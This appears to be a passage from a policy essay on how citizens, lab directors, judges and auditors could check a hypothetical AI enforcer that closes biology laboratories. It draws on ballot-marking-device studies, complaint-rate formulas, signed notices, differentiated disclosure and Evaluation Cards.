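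Only some of the steps in a single shutdown could meet the court's standard. Citizens could check whether the order named a rule in the treaty, whether five of the seven officials signed it and whether the laboratory got a hearing by the deadline. They could not check whether a genetic sequence belonged to a forbidden virus. A voter can compare a printed ballot with a choice they remember making, but most people have nothing to compare a genetic sequence with.

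Under the court's approach to exceptions, public safety could justify keeping the sequence secret but not hiding who signed the order.

### Do people look?

Many American polling places use ballot-marking devices, which resemble the printing machine that the German court suggested. The voter chooses candidates on a screen, the device prints a paper ballot, and the voter puts it into a scanner. If someone has tampered with the device so that it prints the wrong names, recounting the paper will not reveal the fraud, so the voter has to notice that the names are wrong.

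*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) tested whether voters would notice errors on their printed ballots. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that the study was about how easy a new voting machine was to use. The ballot had 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm ballot, and the researchers had altered real voting machines so that every printout was wrong in one contest. They tried different ways of prompting people to check their printouts.

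| What participants saw or heard | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
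| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Prompts seem to work better when they come just before the last chance to act. The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. Having a written list to compare with the printout probably helped a lot, but the last two groups were very small. Their lists were also random, so participants may have checked them more carefully than they would have checked their own choices.

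Twelve participants wrote that they felt reassured by the paper record or would only be comfortable voting on paper. Only three of the twelve had noticed that their own paper was wrong. Five people who spotted an error thought they might have caused it themselves.

People can check a printed ballot accurately when they have to. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022), participants were required to compare their printouts with the list they had voted from, and made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020), found that most voters could detect changes but most did not check. Behaviour in real elections looks similar. The computer scientist Appel reports in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* that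 Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks observed a polling place where half the voters did not inspect their 18-contest ballots and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds.

Estonians who vote online can use an app to confirm that their vote has reached the state's server. *I-voting* (2025), an article from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that nearly 10 per cent of online voters did so in the 2024 European election, the highest share so far. The figure was 3.4 per cent in a first trial in 2013.

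### When a few checkers are enough

Ten per cent can be plenty. Suppose an attacker blocks *K* votes, and each affected voter has a chance *d* of noticing and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports anything is

*(1 − d)ᴷ*

With *d* at 10 per cent, an attacker who blocks ten votes has a 35 per cent chance of getting no complaints, while one who blocks a hundred has about one chance in 38,000. Large frauds are therefore very hard to hide completely, even if nine voters in ten never check.

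But a complaint exposes fraud only if officials take it seriously, and they will usually assume that one confused voter pressed the wrong button. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints an election-changing fraud would cause. Suppose the real winner leads by a share *m* of the votes. Each vote that the machines switch to the other candidate narrows the gap by two, and voters who notice get their ballots corrected. To erase the lead, the machines have to alter a share *m* ÷ [2(1 − *d*)] of the ballots, so the share of all voters who complain is

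*complaints = md ÷ [2(1 − d)]*

In a race with a 1 per cent margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place, a reporting rate of 80 per cent would produce 20 complaints per polling place, which might prompt an investigation. A rate of 20 per cent would produce 1.25 complaints per polling place. The 6.6 per cent rate measured in the libraries would produce about one complaint for every three polling places, and the wrong candidate would probably take office.

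Officials could act on fewer complaints, but drastic responses need strong evidence. Suppose a race has a 0.5 per cent margin. If officials would rerun the election only after 1 per cent of voters complained, more than 80 per cent of affected voters would have to report the error. If complaints from 0.1 per cent were enough to start an investigation, 29 per cent of affected voters would have to report it. A low threshold also makes it easier for troublemakers to set off false alarms.

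Attackers can also avoid the people who check. A compromised machine might alter only the ballots of voters who use large text or who leave some contests blank. A voter who notices a change cannot prove what they chose on the screen. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, argue that paper ballots give no assurance unless they accurately record what voters wanted. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, is more optimistic and describes audits that officials could use to gain confidence in the machines. Such audits may be good security, but voters who didn't check their own printouts would again be relying on officials.

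### A notice the director can check

The laboratory's director would be better placed than a voter with a misprinted ballot. The director would notice a shutdown, so almost every wrongful one would produce a complaint. The enforcer could also be required to send the director a signed notice stating the rule, the time, the evidence and the officials who approved the order. If the public log later listed a different reason, the director could show anyone the notice, so the complaint would not depend on the director's memory or honesty.

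People who worked at the laboratory could check much of the notice without any expertise. They would know, for example, whether the laboratory had bought a second DNA synthesiser in March, as the notice claimed. The director could confirm that the case appeared in the public log under its own number. If every closed laboratory did this, the enforcer could not leave a shutdown out of its statistics without somebody noticing. The notice should include a clear question and a deadline, because the ballot experiments suggest that people check when asked at the right moment.

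Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on governments' use of algorithms, is sceptical of explanations aimed at individuals. One popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, tells people what would have changed the decision. The director might learn that the laboratory would have stayed open if it had registered its second synthesiser. That would help the director reopen it, but the explanation takes the registration rule as given and leaves the director dependent on whoever wrote it. Pamuk argues that explanations should help the public scrutinise those in power. The states could move towards this by letting laboratories pool their notices. Fifty directors comparing notices might discover that the enforcer applied the registration rule in some countries and ignored it in others, a pattern that one director could not see from a single notice about an unregistered machine.

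Notices would not reveal weapons laboratories that the enforcer had wrongly spared, because nobody who received a notice would complain. In the formula, *d* would be zero, so someone would have to look at the whole log to find them.

### One record for several kinds of reader

Different readers could work from the same record at different levels of detail, which Cofone and Strandburg call differentiated disclosure. They treat public disclosure as the "gold standard" and would add narrower audiences where the public cannot interpret the material or publishing it would do harm. Independent auditors, expert agencies, courts and organisations representing the people affected could see the rest.

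Each extra audience brings a risk, because people who read disclosures on the public's behalf may serve their own interests. Cofone and Strandburg think a government agency is best suited to checking private companies, so it is a less natural choice for checking an enforcer that governments created. They would consider who funds the auditors, and suggest that representatives might owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. A scientific academy could take on such a duty to closed laboratories. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that checking an AI system may take expertise in both data science and the subject at hand, which few bodies have.

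Their proposal also lets citizens see how an enforcer's decisions fall on different groups, which an operator can publish before anyone has worked out which shutdowns were mistakes. Anyone could then see, for example, that the enforcer had closed one laboratory in 50 in one country and one in 2,000 in another. The first country's laboratories might simply be more dangerous, but the enforcer would have to explain a large gap, just as it would with uneven error rates. Under the proposal, an operator's claim not to know its own error rates would be a warning sign, and perhaps a reason to ban the system.

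For the closed biology laboratory, the arrangement might look like this.

| Reader | What they receive | What they can check themselves | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | A one-page summary and shutdown rates by country | Whether the order cites a treaty rule, has enough signatures and got a hearing on time | That the biological evidence was sound |
| The director | A signed notice and the evidence about this laboratory | Whether the evidence matches the freezers and the purchase records | How the enforcer treated other laboratories |
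| Appeal judges | The full case, including the sequence, in a closed hearing | Whether the alleged conduct falls under the rule | The virologists' reading of the sequence |
| Auditors | The code and the whole log | Whether similar laboratories received similar treatment | Whatever the log leaves out |

Each of the seven officials could keep a public list of the orders they had signed. Citizens could then compare two lists, which takes no training, instead of having to understand digital signatures.

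#### Two views of the same test results

An existing website shows how a summary and a detailed record can work together. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models and built two views of them. The research view lists technical settings and any that are missing. The summary view, which people see first, gives the same information in plain language. Where the research view lists missing prompt settings, the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also gives each test's purpose, main caveat and intended use, including what the test measures. A reader who doubts a headline score can trace it to the specific test and scoring rule behind it.

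Evaluation Cards report what is missing and leave the judgement to the reader. They give no overall grade, so developers have no single score to optimize for. The enforcer's public summary could work the same way. A citizen who knows no biology could still learn something important about the laboratory case from a sentence such as "No sensor outside the enforcer's control confirmed this reading." Fixed rules should produce these sentences from the fields in the log, so that the enforcer cannot choose flattering words and anyone with the log can reproduce the summary.

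A summary cannot include information that nobody recorded. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

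Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who generally reacted positively to the cards. One said the time saved was "huge". The researchers have not yet systematically tested how well people use the cards, and they interviewed none of the 12 as ordinary members of the public. Before relying on such summaries, the states should give them to randomly chosen citizens and see whether they can tell a well-supported shutdown from a badly supported one.

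### Could simple checks make the enforcer worse?

Nguyen worries that experts may avoid doing what they cannot justify to the public, and this worry applies to simple checks too. Some of the experts' reasons are hard to explain to anyone. A paediatrician may see at a glance, from a baby's colour and movement, that it is ill, without being able to explain fully how they can tell.

At worst, experts adopt the public measure as their own goal. Nguyen gives the example of American law schools, which at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values. Within a decade, most of their administrators seem to have made a higher ranking their main aim.

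A measure can make success look like failure. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by how many traffickers they convicted. Reducing poverty can prevent trafficking, but it leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so a country that succeeded this way looked worse. Citizens who judged the enforcer by the number of weapons laboratories it closed would make the same mistake. An enforcer that persuaded suppliers to refuse dangerous orders might prevent more attacks while closing fewer laboratories.

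The best reply is to let laypeople check how the enforcer uses its power and let experts check its scientific reasons. Voters can check a printed ballot without engineers having to simplify the voting machine's software. Likewise, a rule that a laboratory must get a hearing within two days limits what the enforcer may do without limiting the evidence it may rely on. The enforcer could act on a pattern of purchases that only a virologist would find alarming, as long as it explained the pattern to independent virologists soon afterwards.

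This reply fits Nguyen's distinctions. The objection mainly concerns public assessment of expert work such as medicine, science and art. Nguyen treats oversight of elected officials as a separate problem, and thinks close scrutiny is usually appropriate for politically powerful people. The enforcer would be both expert and powerful, so it needs both kinds of check.

The states could also vary how much the public can do with what it learns. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* (2025) distinguishes disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and exposing experts to public criticism and sanctions, and argues that each can backfire in a different way. The states could impose an automatic penalty for a missed hearing but let people criticize the scientific reasoning without any penalty following. Nguyen would answer that constant scrutiny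 affects people even without sanctions. An AI might be less sensitive to scrutiny if its designers kept public approval out of its training, but the officials who run it would still see the public's criticism.

Procedural checks can become a formality too, because the officials might sign whatever reaches them, and a proof about their keys would not reveal this. The states could ask each official to write down the evidence that persuaded them, and have virologists review a random sample of these statements. The director's neighbours could then confirm that the signatures, the hearing and the review took place, but they would still depend on the virologists to tell them what was in the freezer.
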